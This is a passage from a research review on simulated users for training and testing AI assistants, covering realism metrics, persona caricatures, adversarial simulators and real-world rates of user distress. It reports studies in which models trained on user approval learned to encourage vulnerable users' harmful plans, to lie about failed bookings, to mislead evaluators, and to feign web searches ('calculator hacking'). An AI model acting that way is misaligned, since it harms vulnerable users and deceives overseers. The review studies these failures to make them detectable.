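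These results are strong for ordinary customers, but the overlap barely measures rare behaviour. The base simulator used emotional language at about 12 times the human rate and still had a 72% overlap on that feature, probably because most conversations contain no emotional language. If one customer in a thousand behaved in some distinctive way and the simulator never did, the overlap on any feature would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. There is also a 61% chance that none of the 495 reference conversations would contain such a customer, in which case nothing in the reference data would lead the search to produce one.

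A simulator can also be classified as human without matching real users in every way. On general chatbot conversations from WildChat, the classifier gave the evolved users an average 99.0% chance of being human and real users 98.9%. But the evolved users matched real users less closely than the base simulator did in how they gave out information (56% against 63%).

The researchers then tested whether training on the evolved customers helps an assistant with real people. They trained one assistant on conversations with the base simulator and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the evolved customers. In 239 live chats with 36 participants, the first assistant completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. Participants reported unwanted actions in 18.6% of chats with the first and 10.2% with the second. If each assistant had about half the chats, chance could easily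 explain the seven-point difference in task completion. The reduction in unwanted actions is more promising, though still uncertain. Even so, the researchers tested their result on people, which Shim and colleagues didn't do.

### Profiles taken from real users

A developer can also skip the search and copy individual users. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 profiles from WildChat conversations. For each user, GPT-4o read the conversation history and wrote up to 15 style instructions, with quotations as examples. One instruction was to repeat words for emphasis, followed by the user's phrase "the most the most famous food". The profiles also include any known or inferred details such as age and education.

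Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in tasks from 600 real conversations, with and without the original user's profile. A language model judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour. Without profiles, the match rates were 6% to 8% for mood, writing style, how users gave information and the pace of the conversation. The rate for technical knowledge was 93%, which brought the average up to 24.2%. Profiles raised the average to 45.3%. Technical knowledge didn't improve, so the average for the other four aspects rose from about 7% to 33%.

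Some of this gain may come from profiles that contained information from the conversation the simulator was trying to match. In 150 of the 600 cases, the user had only one conversation, so the profile was based on that same conversation. Zhu and colleagues removed the quotations in these cases but kept the instructions. The profiles are drawn from non-toxic English conversations with at least three substantial turns, so they probably include few hostile users or people who gave up early.

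Copying a user's style can still expose dangerous misunderstandings, even when the user's goal is not difficult. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel two reservations. A simulated user without a profile named both and told the assistant not to change anything for other passengers. A user with a terse profile asked the assistant to proceed with the reservations "as listed", and it cancelled four. Another simulated user demanded a refund in capital letters, and the assistant treated this as a request to cancel.

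### Why instructions produce caricatures

Zhu and colleagues also studied prompts that tell the simulator to be difficult. Some tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, include instructions such as "You are extremely distraught". In response, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o just said that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's rate of frustrated wording rose from 2.1% to 16.7%, and its average message grew from 514 characters to 1,218. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, rising from 0.9% to 1.2%.

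The same instruction therefore produces different kinds of users with different models. Removing the instructions raised the assistant's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains for all six simulators, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. Some of the retail improvement may have come from removing realistic difficulty, since upset customers can be harder to help, but part of the benchmark's difficulty probably came from the simulators overacting.

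This also helps explain why Shim and colleagues found that prompts alone added little difficulty. Their simulator, GPT-4.1-mini, may underreact to such instructions, as GPT-4o did. Even if it follows them, a customer who rants can be easy to help if every angry message includes the order number.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely simulated users follow their descriptions. A language model read real WildChat conversations and described each user's traits, such as familiarity with computers. Other models then played users with those traits, and a judge rated how well each conversation fitted its description. The simulated users fitted the descriptions better than the real users did, scoring 0.90 against 0.72, and their scores varied much less. However, simulators given a summary of a whole conversation fitted it slightly less well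 than the real users did.

People don't show a trait in everything they write. Suppose an impatient person shows impatience in 20% of messages, independently each time. The chance that all eight messages in a conversation show it is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. A simulator that follows the instruction "be impatient" in every message produces such a conversation every time, though each message might be believable by itself.

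If real users almost never write such conversations, their importance weights are close to zero, even though they look like tail cases because they are extreme and unlike ordinary use. A thousand of them would add almost no information about real impatient users, and training on them could teach an assistant to recognise impatience by signs that real people rarely show. A dataset can therefore seem to cover hostility or distress very well while missing the forms these take in real users.

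Following a persona closely is weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested *MatrAIx*, a system with 8.3 billion persona records, and found that simulated users correctly expressed or suppressed an assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials. They argue that an imperfect but diverse population can still expose unusual failures before release. That is reasonable for finding bugs, because a developer can check each one. But the 91.5% success rate shows only that the models followed instructions, and an exaggerated user would easily pass the same test.

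Labels taken from real conversations can cause a related problem, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call look-ahead bias because the label contains information about what happened later in the conversation. Suppose a developer labels users in old logs as frustrated and trains a simulator to write their messages given that label. Many of those users were frustrated because the old assistant was unhelpful. When the simulator is paired with a better assistant, the label still makes it end up frustrated, so it complains about good answers.

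Researchers had people and simulators shop for shoes with assistants of different styles. When a simulator trained in the standard way was paired with an unfamiliar, very terse assistant, 26.8% of its behaviour was negative in tone, compared with 11.9% for people. The researchers then trained a simulator to predict the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far, and gave it a description of the assistant. For this simulator, the figure was 12.2%.

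To fix stress tests, they propose specifying something true before the conversation starts, such as low patience, and letting the frustration depend on what the assistant does. Shim and colleagues' impatient customer partly works this way, because it gets angry only after a failure or delay. But once angry, it stays cynical for the rest of the conversation, so it can't be used to test whether an assistant can calm someone down.

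### Training a simulator on synthetic replies

Developers could try to fix unrealistic simulators by training them further on replies written by another language model. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua, describes an attempt to do this for HumanLM, a project on simulating users. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to online posts and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same amount of computing and the same reinforcement learning method. Each model earned a higher reward when its reply was closer in meaning to the example.

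The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic replies but hardly changed for the one trained on real replies. A developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have concluded that the method worked.

Wu and Khatua attribute the difference to how predictable the two kinds of reply are. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B, a model that hadn't seen either dataset, assigned to the words in each reply. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, even though a different company had trained GPT-4o-mini. Real replies were less predictable and varied much more. When a post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, the language model gave a balanced answer or, with a better prompt, picked a side for much the same reasons each time. Many real people mocked the person who posted it.

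The experiment doesn't rule out learning from real replies, because a reward for resembling one particular reply is hard to get when people might reasonably write many different things. If a post attracts 20 equally common kinds of reply, even a perfect simulator would match the example's kind only 5% of the time. UserLM-8b, which was trained to predict real users' messages rather than to get such a reward, did come closer to real users on several measures.

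The result shows that progress on synthetic users can be misleading. A developer could generate thousands of distressed users with one model, train a simulator on them and see its scores improve, while the simulator learned only how language models write distress. Wu and Khatua suggest that a small amount of real data might help generate more varied synthetic replies. For rare behaviour, a developer would need to start from real conversations with hostile, confused or distressed users.

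## Training experiments with simulated users

A realism score compares a simulator's messages with people's, but it doesn't show what an assistant learns from them. A more realistic simulator may not train a better assistant, since the physics tutor that did best had trained on an unrealistic student. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues tested the simulator's effect directly by training several assistants that differed only in their simulated users, then letting real people use them.

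### One assistant, four simulators

They started from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained a separate copy of it with each simulator by reinforcement learning. The scoring rubric and the two models that judged the conversations stayed the same throughout. All the simulators were versions of one larger Qwen model:

- a plain role-player, which had only instructions and the user's intent
- a role-player whose conversations opened with a real user's first message
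- a role-player with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user
- a fine-tuned simulator, trained on real users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

One test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations that the simulators hadn't trained on. The assistant wrote the last reply, and other language models acted as judges, checking it against about 11 requirements. The researchers also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with and had the judges score the conversations out of 100.

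| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with the plain role-player | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

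Almost ten points separate the best of the four trained assistants from the worst when they are tested with the fine-tuned simulator. A developer who tested them only with the plain role-player would think they were equally good. In the 2005 flight-booking experiments, tests with the bigram model also failed to distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

In the user study, 283 people each chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the plain role-player in 57.3%, both clearly above chance. Training with the plain role-player had raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people preferred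 this assistant to the starting model in only 50.6% of comparisons (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which is not clearly different from chance.

The more realistic simulator produced the better assistant, though by a modest margin. People still preferred the untrained model in about two comparisons out of five. They never tried the assistants trained with real openings or personas, so the evidence for these intermediate steps comes only from automated tests. On WildBench, training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a 12.9-point advantage over training with the plain role-player in creative writing, but made no significant difference in maths or coding.

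Using a more capable model to play the personas didn't help much. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the assistant met 59.2% of the requirements instead of 57.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants, which met 60.7% of the requirements with a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 64.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately, which suggests that the benefit came from the real data and not from fluent writing.

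That data contained few of the users who matter most for safety. Suh and colleagues used a version of WildChat from which its publishers had removed toxic conversations. They also dropped any conversation whose opening contained a seven-word phrase that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. They meant this filter to remove copied templates, but it would also remove popular jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The study's participants wrote blog posts and personal statements, so it provides good evidence about ordinary users but almost none about hostile or distressed ones.

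### Smaller gains from further realism

Later work found a much smaller advantage. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that writes a private assessment of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before it writes the user's next message. The rating can serve as the assistant's reward, so training needs no separate judge and uses less than half the compute.

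They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant that met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8% to 40.5% after training with an ordinary prompted simulator, and 41.1% to 41.4% after training with the new one. The more realistic simulator therefore added between one and two points, compared with a gap of about eight between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator in the earlier study. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that every training conversation began with a real user's message, whichever simulator followed. When Suh and colleagues gave their role-player real openings, the gap fell to five points. The smaller gain may also be partly due to chance, because the reported margins of error cover repeated answers from one trained model, not repeated training runs.

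Phan and colleagues instead trained their simulator to be difficult. They identified 13 patterns in what real users had reported thinking during conversations, such as keeping a criterion to themselves, gradually changing the requirements or not answering clarifying questions. During training, the simulator lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of showing it, which is a sensible remedy for simulated users who announce their impatience or despair.

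Across eight sets of interactive tasks, agents trained with this simulator scored 29.5 on average, while agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user scored 26.1. The agents trained with this simulator also did better with all nine test simulators, none of which was used in training. This is encouraging, but no human users tested the trained agents. The simulator was also trained on human conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 13 behaviours contributed.

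### A simulator trained against a detector

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) used data from people whose behaviour was much closer to the rare cases that matter for safety. The data were conversations between real users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the research team works. The users had agreed to let researchers use their anonymised conversations.

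They began by fine-tuning a Llama model on real sessions. Going from 40,000 sessions to 160,000 made its phrasing less varied, because it learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. To restore the variety, they set the simulator (the generator) against a second model (the discriminator) that tries to detect simulated users:

1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots.
2. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. After each user message, it estimates the probability p that the user is real.
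3. Each simulated message gets a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds, ln[p_t/(1 − p_t)] − ln[p_{t−1}/(1 − p_{t−1})]. A message that lowers p from 50% to 20% gets −1.4.
4. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The researchers pair a better message with a worse one, and keep the pair only if one has a positive reward and the other a negative one.
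5. The simulator trains on these pairs to prefer the better messages. A new discriminator then trains on the improved simulator, and the loop starts again. The researchers ran it three times.

The loop does not reward simulated users for making the chatbot fail. The researchers expected simulated users who behave like real ones to run into the same failures.

To check this, they had GPT-5 mark every chatbot message that had one of more than 35 faults, from repeating a question to giving no crisis resources when a user mentions suicide. They calculated the share of faulty messages for 14 chatbots, once with real users and once with simulated ones. The two shares had a correlation of 0.53 before the adversarial training, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. With a prompted Llama model that had no fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.63. Because there were only 14 chatbots, the 95% interval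 around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, so the adversarial training probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

The simulated users also became harder to recognise. When members of the research team saw a real and a simulated session side by side, they picked the real one 67% of the time before the loop and 55% after three rounds. Guessing would give 50%. The discriminator still did better than chance, especially in longer conversations.

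Prompted simulators were far too easy-going. About 0.5% of real users' messages were aggressive towards the chatbot, while GPT-4o playing the user was almost never aggressive. The fine-tuned simulators came close to the real mix of behaviours. Three rounds of adversarial training against a discriminator did not change the overall error in that mix, so the difficult behaviour came from the real sessions used for fine-tuning.

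A discriminator's accuracy, like other measures of realism, barely changes when a simulator omits a rare behaviour. If a simulator were perfect except that it never produced a behaviour seen in 0.1% of real users, the best possible discriminator would correctly classify only 50.05% of conversations in an equal mix of real and simulated ones.

Zhu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving the simulator a real user's profile and a summary of the session it is supposed to reproduce. A crisis in the real data can then carry over into the simulation. However, this method has the same look-ahead bias as other simulators trained on labelled logs, since the summary may include how the user reacted to the old chatbot. The published correlations also combine all kinds of fault, so they don't show how well simulated users predict failures in a crisis.

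### Training on simulated sessions, then testing on real users

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to training. The company fine-tuned three chatbots on examples of faults generated with the simulator, to make such faults rarer. It then ran an A/B test that gave some real users the original version of a chatbot and others the fine-tuned version. The table shows the share of chatbot messages with a fault.

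| Chatbot | Real users, original | Real users, fine-tuned | Simulated users, original | Simulated users, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen | 2.71% | 3.56% | 2.65% | 3.25% |
| Based on Llama | 2.32% | 2.64% | 2.42% | 2.87% |
| Based on GPT | 1.54% | 1.42% | 1.78% | 2.13% |

The training failed. With real users, faults became about 30% more common in the Qwen chatbot. That increase was statistically significant, but the other two changes could be due to chance. Even the significant result may be less certain than it looks, because faults in the same conversation aren't independent.

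Zhu and colleagues argue from the experiment that the simulator could have warned the company, and it did predict the rise in the Qwen chatbot's faults. They also say that the simulated and real results moved in the same direction for all three chatbots, but in their own figures, the GPT chatbot's faults rose with simulated users and fell slightly with real ones.

A simulator can therefore be useful for testing an assistant even when training on its conversations does harm. The company didn't train a comparison chatbot on faults from real sessions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulated users, the labels or the training method caused the harm.

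### When the user's approval is the reward

In the Ash experiment, the developers decided what counted as a fault. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already studied what happens when the simulated user decides. Real users similarly decide when a developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds. In most settings, a copy of the original model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

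In the therapy setting, users described urges to gamble, drink, steal or become violent, and at first all of them gave high ratings to replies that supported the urge. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage these urges. In one conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way, with profiles that described someone gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% were independent people who didn't reward harmful support. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful plans while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

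Williams and colleagues show the rates for the 2% experiment only in a graph, but they give figures for a version in which half the users were vulnerable. That version removed the profiles and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model had to use the conversation to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. In another version, the groups differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit that difference even faster than it had learned to exploit gullibility.

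The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify users who reward harm, if they exist, even when they are a small minority. It doesn't measure how many real people would do so, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm.

### How average reward hides the harm

Suppose that ordinary users rate an assistant 7 on average both before and after training. Vulnerable users, who are 2% of the total, rate it 3 before training, when it discourages their plans, and 9 afterwards, when it supports them. The overall average rises from 6.92 to 7.04, which the developer sees as a slight improvement.

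Splitting the ratings by group would make the assistant look even better, because the vulnerable users' rating has tripled. To find the problem, the developer needs to measure harm to vulnerable users separately, without relying on users' approval. If the assistant harms vulnerable users in 75% of their conversations, that is 1.5% of all conversations. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 22% chance of finding no harmful ones.

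Standard tests missed the problem too. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, the test scores improved but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

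The share of vulnerable users in training affects who gets harmed. In the invented example, a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 6 points. Suppose it lowers an ordinary user's by 5. A harmful reply then raises the expected rating whenever the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. If half the users in training are vulnerable, this holds even when the assistant knows nothing about the user. If only 2% are vulnerable, a harmful reply raises the expected rating only when the assistant has a clue that is about 41 times as common among vulnerable users as among others.

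This makes oversampling risky for a reason unrelated to refusals. A developer might raise the share of distressed users in training to give an assistant more practice with them. If the reward is the simulated user's approval, this change means harmful replies can increase the expected reward on weaker evidence that a user is distressed, and therefore with more people.

The simulator built by Naous and colleagues provides this kind of reward when its private ratings are used to train the assistant. They tested whether the trained assistants' replies met a list of requirements, so their tests wouldn't reveal harm to a vulnerable minority. A separate judge reduces the danger only if it can recognise harm that the user welcomes.

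### Later evidence from people

Experiments with people support parts of this argument. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, describes a more recent experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave people advice while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. This is direct evidence that real people's ratings can fail to reflect manipulation. But the researchers gave GPT-4o its objective, whereas the therapy model learned to manipulate from feedback.

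The same review cites a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and colleagues, who found that how often a model tries to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. The 2024 experiment counted manipulative replies, and that count is therefore an uncertain guide to the harm done.

A small group of users can also affect the replies everyone else gets. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's replies. None of these experiments repeats the 2% result with real users.

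### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an assistant on simulated hostile, confused or distressed users and then measured harm among real people of the same kind. Li et al. and Aquilina et al. used simulated vulnerable users to find failures in existing assistants. Their results leave open whether training on those simulated users would fix the failures.

The Ash experiment comes closest, because it tested the trained chatbots on real people who had sought mental-health support. But it counted repetitive questions and failures in a crisis together, and reported no separate result for people in danger. It justifies caution about training on simulated distress, since the one direct attempt didn't work, but one failed method is weak evidence about others. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gives some reason for optimism about milder difficulties, since people reported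 fewer unwanted actions from an assistant trained with the paper's more realistic simulated customers. Those people weren't hostile or in distress.

The missing experiment would have to be large. Suppose an assistant harms 5% of the distressed people who use it, and better training would halve that rate. A developer would need about 900 conversations with distressed people for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If one conversation in a thousand involves distress, each version would need about 900,000 conversations in total.

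A large company has that much traffic. It would still have to find the distressed users, including those who only hint at it.

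## Observations from real conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their own users' conversations for signs of distress. Their results are the best published base rates for any kind of rare user behaviour, but the two companies counted different things, so a developer can't directly use either company's percentage as the rate of distress in a simulated dataset.

### How common distress is

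OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each problem, reviewed them with outside experts and used them to measure real traffic. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale measured the user's vulnerability, where "severe" includes an acute crisis. Another measured the potential for reality distortion, where "severe" means the assistant confirmed a delusion or made something up.

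| Sign or behaviour | Source | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Messages | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | Messages | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Weekly users | 0.15% |
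| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | Messages | 0.03% |
| Severe vulnerability | Sharma and colleagues | Conversations | about 0.3% |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | Sharma and colleagues | Conversations | 0.076% |

These small shares represent a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week, as Platformer calculated.

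The rates per user are higher than the rates per message because a few messages are enough to count someone for the whole week. Suppose 10,000 people each send 30 messages in a week. At OpenAI's rates, seven of them show signs of psychosis or mania. Those signs appear in 30 of the 300,000 messages, or about four messages for each of the seven people. A developer who wants a realistic set of conversations needs the share of conversations that contain such signs, which OpenAI didn't publish.

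The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The rate per user counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint, who are probably the hardest for an assistant to recognise. The difference between Anthropic's 0.3% for severe vulnerability and OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show that Claude's users are more distressed, because Anthropic's category also includes people facing abuse, bereavement or financial collapse, and it counts conversations instead of people.

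At rates this low, small classifier errors can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of all other messages. It will flag 0.019% of messages, nearly twice the true share, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. A team can find the wrong flags by reading the flagged messages. Missed cases are much harder to count, because the team would have to search the unflagged messages, where only about one in 100,000 is a missed case in this example. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off between these errors but published neither error rate.

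Anthropic compared its classifier with human raters, and more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of each other. This is weak evidence about the share of severe cases, because "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe" and the scale has only four levels. The first model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations that deserved at least a "moderate" rating. Chance error is small by comparison, at about 6% of the 0.076% figure in either direction.

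Neither company's figures cover hostile users or ordinary confusion, such as mixing up two medicines. OpenAI's post deals only with mental health, and Sharma and colleagues discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent.

### Long conversations and satisfied users

The conversations with vulnerable people were often far longer than simulated ones. Anthropic grouped similar conversations and had a model summarise each group. In one group, which involved severely vulnerable users, conversations ran from 30 to more than 200 exchanges. Suh and colleagues stopped their simulated conversations after five exchanges, and the simulations of psychiatric patients lasted 10 to 16 turns. Length matters because most conversations with a potential for reality distortion got worse as they went on. The user asked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on it.

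Many of these users were pleased with the result. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

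This real-world evidence supports the simulated therapy experiment, in which a model learned from users' approval to encourage their harmful plans. It is weaker than experimental evidence because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of harmful replies much on prompts written to invite distortion.

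### Base rates that change

Training data that matches last year's frequencies of user requests may already be out of date. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which practical advice has become the most common use, at 28.1%. A dataset that kept the July 2024 share of writing requests would overrepresent them by a factor of about 1.6.

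A shift in the subjects people discuss can change how often risky conversations occur, because risk depends heavily on the subject. In Anthropic's data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If people move from coding to personal advice, the overall rate rises even if nobody behaves differently within either subject.

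Reweighting an old dataset by subject would correct for a change in what users talk about, but probably not for all of what happened in 2025. In the rated conversations, the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The riskiest subjects came up more often, but the rate also rose within them. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. New models came out at about the same time, but the rise was gradual.

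### Replaying real openings

OpenAI also uses logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested on its GPT-5 models, messages from real people take the place of a simulated user:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
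2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.
4. The researchers fix a set of grader instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

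The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine include lying about tools. The study measured models but did not train them, so it can't show whether real openings make better training data than simulated ones.

Replay avoids several problems with simulated users. Real people wrote the openings, so terse, confused and angry messages occur in their natural proportions, apart from the conversations that OpenAI excluded. Models also seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For standard evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%. Those evaluations were mostly exam questions, coding tasks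 and staged scenarios, so the result doesn't show how easily a model would recognise a good user simulator.

### Forecasts and actual rates

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests include prompts chosen because they made earlier models fail. Its 2025 mental-health update shows how hard it is to predict results in real traffic from difficult prompts. On a difficult test about psychosis and mania, the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. On the suicide and self-harm test, the reduction was 61%, close to the 65% estimated for real traffic, so the size of the error varies between the two topics.

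Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the adversarially chosen prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the chosen prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they never made any of the models fail and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the chosen prompts in 7. When small changes are also counted, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the chosen prompts in 16.

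The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close to the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation.

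A better comparison is with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9. That is encouraging for anyone worried about sudden changes, but developers don't know before release which categories will change.

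The researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method after the release and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the real rates. Later they corrected two errors in the data for the comparison methods. None of the three versions was significantly better than assuming no change.

In all three categories closest to distressed users, and in the category with the largest error, replay did worse than assuming no change. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

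| Misbehaviour | Replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous model's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21. The self-harm figures could differ by chance, since a rate of 3.7 in 100,000 means only about 26 cases in 700,000 conversations. But the real rate of encouraging emotional dependence was three times the forecast, too large a difference to be chance.

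The overall score hardly registers failures this rare. If graders find K cases among N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]/N,

where lower is better. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right, and common misbehaviour dominates it. Stating fabricated facts, which happened in 322 of every 100,000 replies, affected the comparison with the no-change forecast about 700 times as much as self-harm did.

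Each of these rates depends on both how often people ask for something and how often the model fails, so none of them can be used to work out how many users are hostile or distressed. About 16 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies helped with violent wrongdoing. Requests for such help would make up 1.6% of traffic if the model complied with 1% of them, but only 0.16% if it complied with 10%. A developer deciding how many hostile users to simulate would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

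In one case, the replay audit would have caught a new behaviour, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Williams and colleagues treat this as limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit after the fact.

### Changed users or an imperfect replay?

A forecast for a new model can go wrong because people talk to it differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product:

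forecast/real rate = (forecast/own-openings rate) × (own-openings rate/real rate).

The first factor compares old and new openings with the model and replay conditions held fixed, so it reflects changes in the conversations. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of openings, so it reflects flaws in the replay. For example, suppose the real rate is 30, the replay gives 10 with new openings, and the forecast, which uses old openings, is 15. The flaws in the replay cut the rate to a third, the old openings raise it by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast is half the real rate.

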